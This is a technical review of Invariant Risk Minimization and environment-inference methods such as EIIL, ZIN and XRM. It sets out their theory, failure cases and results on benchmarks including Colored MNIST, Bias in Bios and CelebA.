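Arjovsky and colleagues kept $\lambda$, the weight on IRM's invariance penalty, at 1 for the first 50 to 250 training steps and then raised it to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000. On Colored MNIST, their IRM network scored 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% at test. ERM scored 17.1% at test, and the best possible invariant rule would score 75%.

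That 66.9% overstates IRM's performance, however. Kamath and colleagues report that the original experiment chose IRM's settings by accuracy on the training and test environments together, and ERM's arbitrarily. When they reran the comparison with random settings for both methods and squared error as the loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But the network that best minimised the IRMv1 objective in training had a notably worse test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. They know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$ without test data.

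A very large $\lambda$ is also dangerous, because error rates in finite samples never match exactly across environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape predicted the wrong label 25% of the time and colour did so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these rates, the strict constraint leads to the shape rule. They then imitated sampling noise by changing the error rates for shape to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. No informative predictor then satisfied the constraint, so the strict version returned zero for every input. IRMv1 tolerated the noise at moderate values of $\lambda$ but switched abruptly to the zero predictor at larger ones.

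### Mixed variables and hidden confounders

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on simulated regressions with ten causes and ten consequences of $Y$, and three training environments. In half of the setups, a rotation mixed the variables, as in the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$. Half of the setups also had a hidden confounder. IRMv1 estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight setups, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

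IRM does not generally solve hidden confounding, though. In the earlier example with $X_1$ and a hidden $U$, the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1.5 in one environment and 1.25 in the other, so a linear predictor $bX_1$ satisfies the IRM constraint in both only if $b = 0$. A large $\lambda$ therefore leads to a useless predictor, and a small $\lambda$ leads to a coefficient between 1.25 and 1.5. Neither recovers the causal coefficient of 1. As with ICP, measuring $U$ would solve the problem.

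Shifts in class frequency cause a similar failure when the label generates the input, as when a film's genre shapes its plot summary. Grunenwald and colleagues derive this from Bayes' theorem. If thrillers and romances are equally common in one environment but romances are nine times as common as thrillers in another, the odds that a given text is a romance are nine times as high in the second. Romances are written the same way in both environments, yet no classifier that uses the text is optimal in both. IRM therefore penalises the genuine features along with the spurious ones.

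### How many environments a linear model needs

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST because colour is its only spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, determine how many are necessary in general. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and the same variance in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The input is a one-to-one function of all these features. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments.

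Suppose the function is linear and so is the representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the following:

- If $E > d_e$, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features. This needs mild conditions that exclude numerical coincidences.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has both a lower logistic loss and a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor.

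The best invariant predictor is thus the optimum of the IRM objective exactly when there are more environments than environmental features.

Several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their means for $y = 1$ are 1 and 2 in environment 1, and 2 and 1 in environment 2. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the environments, but their sum divided by $\sqrt 2$ has mean 2.12 and variance 1 in both. The best classifier on this scaled sum is therefore the same in both environments. It is right 98.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, so IRM's objective favors the sum. If both means then change sign in a test environment, a classifier that uses the sum is right 1.7% of the time. A third training environment, with means of 1 and 1 for example, would have shown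 that the sum is also unstable.

In this example, a predictor that uses no invariant features satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when $E \le d_e$, such a predictor exists and has lower risk in every environment where the combined environmental feature separates the classes better than the invariant features do.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a sufficient condition that requires more environments. For $d$-dimensional inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent directions, they need more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied environments. With 768 activations and $r = 100$, that means at least 676. Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement depends only on the number of environmental features, but they expect complex data to have far more of these than there are environments. Arjovsky and colleagues say that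 two environments are often enough in experiments, but their main example has a single spurious feature, so it doesn't show whether two are enough when there are many.

### Nonlinear models

In the linear case, each new environment leaves fewer ways to build a misleading combination of features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for nonlinear representations by constructing a predictor that behaves well only near the training data. For each label in each training environment, they draw a ball around the typical environmental features. The predictor uses only invariant features inside these balls and does what ERM would do outside them.

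Almost no training data fall outside the balls. For simplicity, let every environmental feature have variance 1, and choose a number $\epsilon > 1$ that sets the radius. The fraction of training data outside is then at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right),$$

which is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this number. On the training data the predictor is practically indistinguishable from the ideal invariant one, and telling them apart from samples would take exponentially many examples.

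A new environment can lie almost entirely outside the balls. This happens once its mean is further than $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from the training means and their mirror images, where a larger $\delta$ means a greater distance. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the inputs. If the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough, and the ERM classifier had worked reasonably well in every training environment, the error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$.

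Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, and they extend the argument to several variants, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. The theorem establishes that a bad predictor can nearly minimise the objective, but not whether gradient descent would find it. The theorem's construction does not cover a network that learned one simple rule and applied it everywhere, but the IRM objective does not favour such a network over the bad predictor.

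### How IRMv1 accepts a colour-dependent rule

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even in the two-bit problem with unlimited data, because it tests only whether rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss. The failure requires neither many spurious features nor a complicated network.

With squared error, the derivative in the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi] = 0$. Consider predictors $\Phi = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Let $a$ be one minus twice the error rate of shape, and let $b_e$ be one minus twice the error rate of colour in environment $e$. The condition becomes

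$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the predictor ignores colour, and $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$, which gives the zero predictor and the shape rule. But $w_2$ need not be zero. The equations also hold for

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

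These extra solutions exist when $a^2 > 1/2$, meaning shape is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. With logistic loss, a similar failure appears when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. The original Colored MNIST, where shape is wrong 25% of the time, is outside both ranges.

Take a case in which shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. The solution with positive $w_2$ is $0.625\,x_1 + 0.331\,x_2$. The table compares its output with the true average label, for images whose shape points to class $+1$:

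| | Output | True average, colour wrong 20% | True average, colour wrong 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Colour disagrees | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The outputs are wrong in all four cases. They are too confident when colour agrees with shape and not confident enough when it disagrees, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. This predictor would violate the full IRM constraint, because a nonlinear classifier could correct the two rows separately, which is impossible when every output is multiplied by the same number.

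More environments do not help, because the reliability of colour, $b_e$, does not appear in the solution and the penalty is therefore zero however often colour is wrong. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects this predictor over the shape rule as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in every training environment, because the predictor then has a lower training loss. If colour later becomes wrong 90% of the time, the predictor's loss rises to 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. In this example all three predictors still assign every image to the class that its shape indicates, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy.

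When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with these error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did no worse. A test with nonlinear classifiers would detect the cancelling errors, but Kamath and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

Even the exact IRM objective can select whichever of two invariant features generalizes worse. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ in every environment. The environments differ in how often $X_2$ is zero and therefore uninformative. If $X_2$ is rarely zero in the training environments, the predictor that uses it has the lower training loss, and IRM selects that predictor. In an environment where $X_2$ is almost always zero, that predictor does no better than a constant.

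Invariance across the training environments does not always extend to other environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of environments in which shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in the first quarter of the range, then becomes steadily less reliable. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter would not reveal the later decline. If the environments instead follow an analytic function, whose behaviour on any small stretch determines it everywhere, almost any two of them are enough for exact IRM when there are finitely many possible inputs.

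### Early benchmarks

Tests on realistic data gave IRM little support at first. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared methods for generalising to new environments and found that ERM, with modern networks and data augmentation, matched the best of them. Grunenwald and colleagues report that WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, also showed no consistent advantage for IRM. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tried IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when they used text genres as environments, and more when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, but still defends invariance across environments as a better guide to truth than probability.

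### Text classifiers with planted cues

The most favourable recent results come from Grunenwald and colleagues, whose three ways of planting a cue and ERM accuracies appear above. They trained the linear layer on top of the frozen DistilBERT once with ERM and once with IRMv1, so both methods adjusted the same weights. Each experiment had two training environments.

Where the label generated the cue, the researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common function words throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment, 90% in the other, and 0% at test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels so that the cue could compete with the content as a predictor. For confounding, a hidden variable altered some of the labels, and the inserted word indicated that variable's value with an error rate of 1% or 10%. At test, the word always indicated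 the wrong value, and the labels were unaltered. For selection, they inserted no words and instead chose examples so that star rating or text length matched the label 70%, 90% or 0% of the time.

In the table, each cell gives IRM's out-of-distribution accuracy, followed by its gain over ERM out of distribution and its loss relative to ERM on data like the training set, both in percentage points:

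| Source of the cue | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates it | 67.2% (+55.5, −5.6) | 79.8% (+38.1, −4.1) | 72.8% (+58.1, −2.2) |
| Common cause | 63.8% (+13.7, −3.6) | 69.9% (+45.5, −11.7) | 69.1% (+6.9, −2.2) |
| Selection | 72.1% (+17.7, −5.5) | 83.6% (+8.0, −4.5) | 70.1% (+49.2, −7.8) |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points out of distribution and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in distribution, where the cue still helps. These experiments have one varying cue and two environments, which is close to the case where the linear theory is most favourable.

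Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the difference between the environments. For the cues from labels and selection, they kept the average agreement at 85% and moved the two environments apart symmetrically, for instance to 75% and 95%. With no difference, IRM has nothing to detect and behaves like ERM. A small difference often started to move the classifier away from the cue, and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

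IRM's advantage over ERM also depends on label noise. As Grunenwald and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 25%, ERM's out-of-distribution accuracy on book reviews with label-generated cues fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed near 67%. On news articles without label noise, however, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM with the default $\lambda$ of 100 only 73.3%. If the content already predicts the label well, using the cue reduces ERM's training loss less, and IRM's penalty can lower accuracy overall.

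These noise results come from the runs that Grunenwald and colleagues used to choose $\lambda$ by out-of-distribution accuracy. A practitioner who does not know how the cue will change could not choose $\lambda$ this way. The exact value sometimes mattered a great deal. With selected news articles and 20% label noise, raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 125 reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%.

The same tuning runs cast doubt on the confounding results in particular. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently beat ERM in these runs, but their figures show ERM ahead under confounding on all three datasets and at every noise level. On the news articles, ERM scored between 78.4% and 87.5% in these runs but only 24.4% in the main experiment. The tuning figures are averages over different strengths of the cue, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, the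 gains of 6.9 to 45.5 points under confounding deserve less trust than the other six gains.

### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments use cues with a meaning of their own. Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies labeled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired professions that are mostly male in the data with mostly female ones, such as physician and nurse, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it. The share of people with the gender typical of their profession was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and zero at test. The experiment again included label noise, at 25%, and $\lambda$ was ten times larger than before.

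Averaged over ten pairs of professions, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and every pair improved. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), mainly because ERM relied more on gender when the rest of the text was less informative. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still below chance.

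The other experiment concerns film reviews. In 5% of them, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment in all such cases in one environment and in 85% in the other. They tested each review unchanged, with the matching name, and with the misleading name:

| | Unchanged | Matching name | Misleading name | All three |
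|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the name. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points on average over the two classes, and IRM's by only 4.9. But overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points. With $\lambda = 10$, overall accuracy was slightly better than ERM's, at 74.5%, but a misleading name still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

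The figure of 4.9 also understates the remaining dependence, because two opposite effects partly cancel in the average. Inserting Morgan Freeman's name in negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Inserting Adam Sandler's name in positive reviews raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so the classifier had begun to use his name in the opposite direction. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's pretraining gave the names unequal associations, which a single penalty suppressed at different rates.

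In all of these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues used their knowledge of the shortcut to build the environments. They inserted the words and names themselves, and used each example's recorded gender, star rating or text length to set how often the cue matched the label. The study therefore shows what IRM can do after someone has identified the spurious feature and made it vary, but it does not test the latent case. With a latent attribute, the environments would have to come from differences between data sources that happen to affect it, or from an estimate made on the pooled data. Dranker and colleagues' test with ordinary text genres is closer to the latent case, and IRM helped little in that test.

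## Finding environments when none are labelled

If nobody recorded which environment each example came from, one can try to infer a split of the pooled data and then train on it as if it were real. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced EIIL, a method that does this. EIIL learns the shape rule on Colored MNIST, but it also learns that rule, wrongly, on a dataset with the same pooled statistics in which colour is the invariant feature. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can rule out this kind of error using only inputs and labels, without further assumptions.

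### Splitting the data where a reference model fails

EIIL first takes a fixed reference model, usually an ERM classifier, and searches for the split of the examples into two groups that makes this model violate invariance most. It then trains a new model on those groups with an invariant learning method such as IRM.

The search uses IRMv1's gradient penalty in reverse. IRMv1 changes the model to make the penalty small, while EIIL changes the split to make it large. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of example $i$'s loss as one scales up the reference model's output, and let $q_i$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to the first group. EIIL chooses the $q_i$ that maximise

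$$\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i q_i\, g_i\right| + \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i (1-q_i)\, g_i\right|.$$

Suppose the reference model follows colour on the pooled Colored MNIST data and gives log-odds of log 5.67 to the class that colour indicates. When colour matches the label, more confidence would lower the loss, and $g_i = -0.26$. When it doesn't match, $g_i = 1.47$. These values average to zero over the whole dataset, so the expression is largest when one group holds all the negative values, which come from images whose colour matches the label, and the other holds all the positive ones. The expression equals 0.44 for this split and 0.09 for the dataset's own environments.

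Grouping the images by label would violate the invariance constraint just as badly, because the average label given colour would again be 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The split would be useless because no feature would be stable across those groups. The gradient expression avoids this split because the positive and negative $g_i$ within each label cancel, making the expression zero.

On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 68.4% for EIIL, 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The gap between EIIL and IRM is about as large as the reported margins of error. They also tested EIIL on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, usually the matching one. Here the second stage was GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background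 was 60.3% with ERM, 78.7% with EIIL and 84.6% with GroupDRO using the true groups. On census data where the relationship of race and sex to income was reversed between training and test, accuracy was 78.8% with EIIL and 31.1% with ERM.

These results depend on a reference model that has learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed. With few flipped labels, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape. EIIL then groups the images whose shape is misleading, which makes shape look unstable. With a hand-coded colour rule as the reference model, EIIL did well at every share of flipped labels.

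On Waterbirds, the reference model worked better when its training stopped early, probably because networks learn the background first. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of this kind reach 79% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with perfectly timed stopping and 68% without it. Practitioners usually use a validation set with group labels to choose when to stop, and Pezeshki and colleagues object that environment inference should make such labels unnecessary.

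### A dataset and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues point out that two different processes produce the pooled frequencies of Colored MNIST (0.6375 for images where shape and colour both match the label, 0.1125 for shape only, 0.2125 for colour only and 0.0375 for neither):

- **Shape is invariant.** This is the original dataset, where only colour's agreement with the label varies, from 80% to 90%.
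- **Colour is invariant.** The label matches colour 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

With environments of equal size, shape matches the label an average of 75% of the time in both processes, and colour matches it an average of 85% of the time. Lin and colleagues built the second dataset from the same digits and tested each method on data where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. One of the methods, learning from failure (LfF), trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples this model gets wrong.

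| Method | True environments? | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Without environments, a method receives the same pooled data in both cases and, apart from chance, learns the same predictor. Suppose this predictor follows shape and colour when they agree, and follows shape in a fraction $s$ of the remaining cases. Its expected accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65s$ on the first test and $0.85 - 0.75s$ on the second, so the two add up to between 85% and 95%. The measured totals are 85.0% for EIIL, 94.6% for ERM and 95.4% for LfF. IRM's total is 151.1%, because the environments allow it to learn a different predictor for each dataset.

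The general theorem rests on a simple construction. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s$ the spurious ones. Any joint distribution satisfies

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes a procedure that draws $X_s$ first, then the label from $X_s$, then $X_v$ from both. Under this procedure, $X_s$ causes the label and $X_v$ is the by-product, but the pooled data have the same distribution as before, so we cannot distinguish the two causal structures by collecting more of the same data.

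A method that works without labelled environments needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data. EIIL assumes that ERM relies on the spurious feature. This is often reasonable for photographs with conspicuous backgrounds, but the pooled data cannot confirm it.

### The choice of split decides the answer

The same pooled data can be split into two groups in many ways. For each split, this table gives the probability of label 1 in both groups, first for images whose shape indicates class 1 and then for images whose colour does. A dash means the group contains no such images.

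| Split by | Given shape = 1 | Given colour = 1 | What looks stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.85 | Both |
| Whether colour agrees with the label | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0 | Shape |
| Whether shape agrees with the label | 1, 0 | 0.85, 0.85 | Colour |
| The label | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Neither |
| Colour | 0.944, 0.346 | 0.85, – | Colour |
| Shape | 0.75, – | 0.944, 0.654 | Shape |
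| Whether shape and colour agree | 0.944, 0.346 | 0.944, 0.654 | Neither |

Splitting the data by whether colour agrees with the label leaves shape 75% accurate in both groups, so an invariant method keeps shape. Splitting by whether shape agrees with the label leaves colour 85% accurate in both groups, so the same method keeps colour. EIIL makes the first split when its reference model relies on colour and the second when the model relies on shape.

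Splitting the images by colour is a mistake, even when colour is the suspected spurious feature, because an invariant method trained on the red and green groups would reject shape and keep colour. Colour carries information about the label that shape lacks, so the relationship between shape and label differs between the groups. Among images whose shape indicates class 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.944 if colour also indicates class 1, and 0.346 if it does not. Shape therefore looks unstable, but the method cannot detect any instability in colour, because each colour occurs in only one group.

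### Two conditions on auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers environments from an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which somebody took a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns each example, possibly in fractions, to one of $K$ groups. For a representation $\Phi$, ZIN compares a shared classifier $\omega$ with a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each group:

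$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the loss on all the data and $R_k$ is the part from group $k$. If a separate classifier does better than the shared one, the representation is not invariant and the bracketed term is positive. The maximisation over $\rho$ searches for the split that makes this term largest. EIIL fixes one split in advance, whereas ZIN searches for the worst split for the representation it is training.

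Write $H(Y \mid A)$ for the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $A$. ZIN needs two conditions:

1. **Every split preserves the invariant features.** For every function $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. In other words, $Z$ adds nothing to what the invariant features already tell us about the label.
2. **Some split exposes each spurious feature.** For each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is a $\rho$ for which $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z))$ is at least some positive constant.

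If $Z$ records the true environments of Colored MNIST, both conditions hold. Knowing the environment doesn't improve shape-based predictions, but it lowers the loss of the best colour-based prediction from 0.423 to 0.413. If $Z$ is colour, the first condition fails badly because knowing $Z$ lowers the loss of the best shape-based prediction from 0.562 to 0.354. Colour-based predictions do not improve.

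Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features, provided that both conditions hold, that the classifiers are flexible enough, and that $\lambda$ lies in a suitable range. The proof also assumes that every feature adds some information about the label, and that combining a spurious feature with others never makes its penalty vanish. The basic result covers selecting features from a list, and Lin and colleagues extend it to linear combinations but not to nonlinear representations.

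The conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, some split penalises the invariant features, and with a large $\lambda$ another set of features has a better objective. If the second fails for some spurious feature, no available split penalises that feature, and keeping it lowers the training loss.

If the split may depend on the label, the first condition always fails, because one group could consist of the examples with label 1. Methods that assign each example to a group freely, such as EIIL, also allow this split. EIIL can still succeed because it uses one particular split rather than the worst one, but its success isn't guaranteed.

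In a simulation, Lin and colleagues gave each example two coordinates, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the $r_2$ range and 80% in the other, whatever the value of $r_1$. The invariant feature matched it 80% of the time everywhere. They then ran ZIN with different choices of $Z$ and tested it in four new environments:

| $Z$ | Condition that fails | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
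|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ and $r_2$ | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| $r_2$ | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| $r_1$ | Second | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input $X$ | First | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| $X$ and the label | First | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With $r_1$ alone, ZIN did no better than ERM, whose worst accuracy was 16.6%. The input contains enough information to expose the spurious feature, but some functions of the input also make the invariant feature look unstable.

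A variable that directly causes the label or results from it is unsuitable as $Z$, because it carries information about the label that the invariant features do not. Checking this requires some knowledge of the causal graph. When trained to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested in Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that climate carries about land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% on this task and ERM 58.3%.

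Their test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, comes closer to the case of a latent attribute. The task is to recognise smiling, and they made smiling correlate with gender in the training data. ZIN received up to seven other annotations (young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes, and chubby) but no gender labels.

| Method | Information about groups | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
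|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN | 1 annotation | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | 4 annotations | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | 7 annotations | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM | Gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Seven annotations closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM in worst-case accuracy. Several are probably rough proxies for gender. "High cheekbones" is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation may partly result from the label, which would violate the first condition. The experiment suggests that ZIN can work despite moderate violations, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

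### Successors to EIIL

XRM (Pezeshki et al.) removes the need to stop the reference model at the right moment. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. If one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may replace that example's label with the network's prediction. For two classes, the probability of replacement is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the network's confidence, so a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. These replacements push both networks further towards whatever feature they learned first. After training, XRM puts an example into the second environment if either network's prediction differs from the example's original label. XRM selects its settings by counting the replaced labels, which requires no group annotations.

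Pezeshki and colleagues then trained GroupDRO on the groups XRM inferred. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, was 78.1%, compared with 70.1% using human annotations and 61.6% using only class labels. The whole advantage over human annotations comes from Colored MNIST (69.7% against 10.1%). On the other six datasets, XRM averages 79.5% and human annotations 80.1%, which is still a strong result for a method without group labels. But XRM relies on networks learning spurious features sooner and more easily than invariant ones, and it uses only inputs and labels, so the mirror-image argument also applies to it.

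Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs such as molecules and propose a way around it. They assume that the spurious relation varies between environments, and that the invariant and spurious parts of a graph never predict the label equally well. Their method, GALA, separates the graphs that an ERM model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the subgraph that examples with the same label share across the two sets. On artificial three-class graphs, GALA scored about 84% when the invariant part was the stronger predictor, compared with 76% to 77% for ERM. When the spurious part was stronger, GALA scored 73% to 76% and ERM scored 43% to 51%.

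As stated, Chen and colleagues' assumptions do not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues write that they do. Both processes satisfy the assumptions, since in each one feature varies and colour predicts the label better than shape in every environment. To succeed on an exact mirror pair, a method would have to use something other than these frequencies, such as a difference in how easily the network learns the two parts.

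More recent work relies on a different assumption. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes a paradox in which identifying spurious relations requires environments, but choosing good environments requires knowing which relations are spurious. Its method generates environments by transforming the data, for example by rotating images, rather than splitting it, and learns how often to apply each transformation jointly with the model.

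For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the average loss under another distribution of transformations exceeds the loss under the learned distribution by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, apart from sampling error. Here $\rho$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the other distribution is from the learned one. The bound is informative only for small changes, since $\rho = 0.02$ allows an increase of 0.1 and $\rho = 0.5$ an increase of 0.5. It also covers only the transformations that somebody chose to list, and listing a change of colour amounts to deciding that colour should not matter.

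Other methods build environments directly from features. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) describes one that estimates which features are environmental, then clusters graphs by those features. In the two-bit example, clustering on a correct estimate of the spurious feature would give the split by colour, which favours colour. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds a check that the inferred environments depend clearly on the input and that their association with the label runs through the input. The check is useful for ruling out arbitrary splits, but any split computed from the input passes its second part. ZIN's first condition is stricter because it requires the association with the label to run through the invariant features alone.

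In some problems, the data show more clearly which environment they came from. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) deals with trajectories from an unknown number of environments. Its method chooses the environment assignments and the model's parameters together to minimise the training loss, the opposite of EIIL's search for the worst split. This suits problems where environments differ in their dynamics and a whole trajectory shows which dynamics apply. It does not identify a spurious feature in a mixture of single examples.

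### Attributes read from activations

A network computes its activations from the input, so any attribute read from them is a function $u(X)$. ZIN did poorly with the whole input as $Z$, which is a reason for caution, but some functions of the input do satisfy both conditions.

An attribute that depends only on the invariant features automatically satisfies the first condition, because it adds no information beyond them. For example, grouping by shape in the table of splits leaves shape stable and exposes colour. This helps little in practice, because one would already have to know that shape is invariant.

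The confounding attribute itself is usually a bad choice for defining environments. It predicts the label in the training data, and if it still does so once the invariant features are known, it violates the first condition, as colour does. If a probe finds such an attribute in the activations, that attribute is a candidate for removal.

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more useful case, in which an attribute is independent of the label but changes how the spurious features relate to the label. Suppose the two environments of Colored MNIST came from two cameras, each of which leaves a recognisable grain in its images. Grain does not predict the label. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time for both kinds of grain, while colour does so 80% of the time for one and 90% for the other. If the activations encode grain,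 splitting the images by grain recovers the true environments, except for images whose grain is misread.

The proof assumes that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies, so a variable that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of it. Any variable that is not an effect of the label is independent of it given the label's direct causes, which are the invariant features. An attribute that is independent of the label therefore meets the first condition. The second condition separately requires the attribute to expose every spurious feature. Unlike the first condition, independence from the label can be tested without knowing the causal graph.

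The theorem applies to variables that are separate entries in the input. It does not extend to arbitrary functions of the activations, as the last row of the table of splits illustrates. That row splits the data by whether shape and colour agree, which a network could easily compute. Each label is equally common in both groups, so this attribute is independent of the label and would pass a test for that independence. But given shape = 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.944 in one group and 0.346 in the other, so the attribute violates the first condition.

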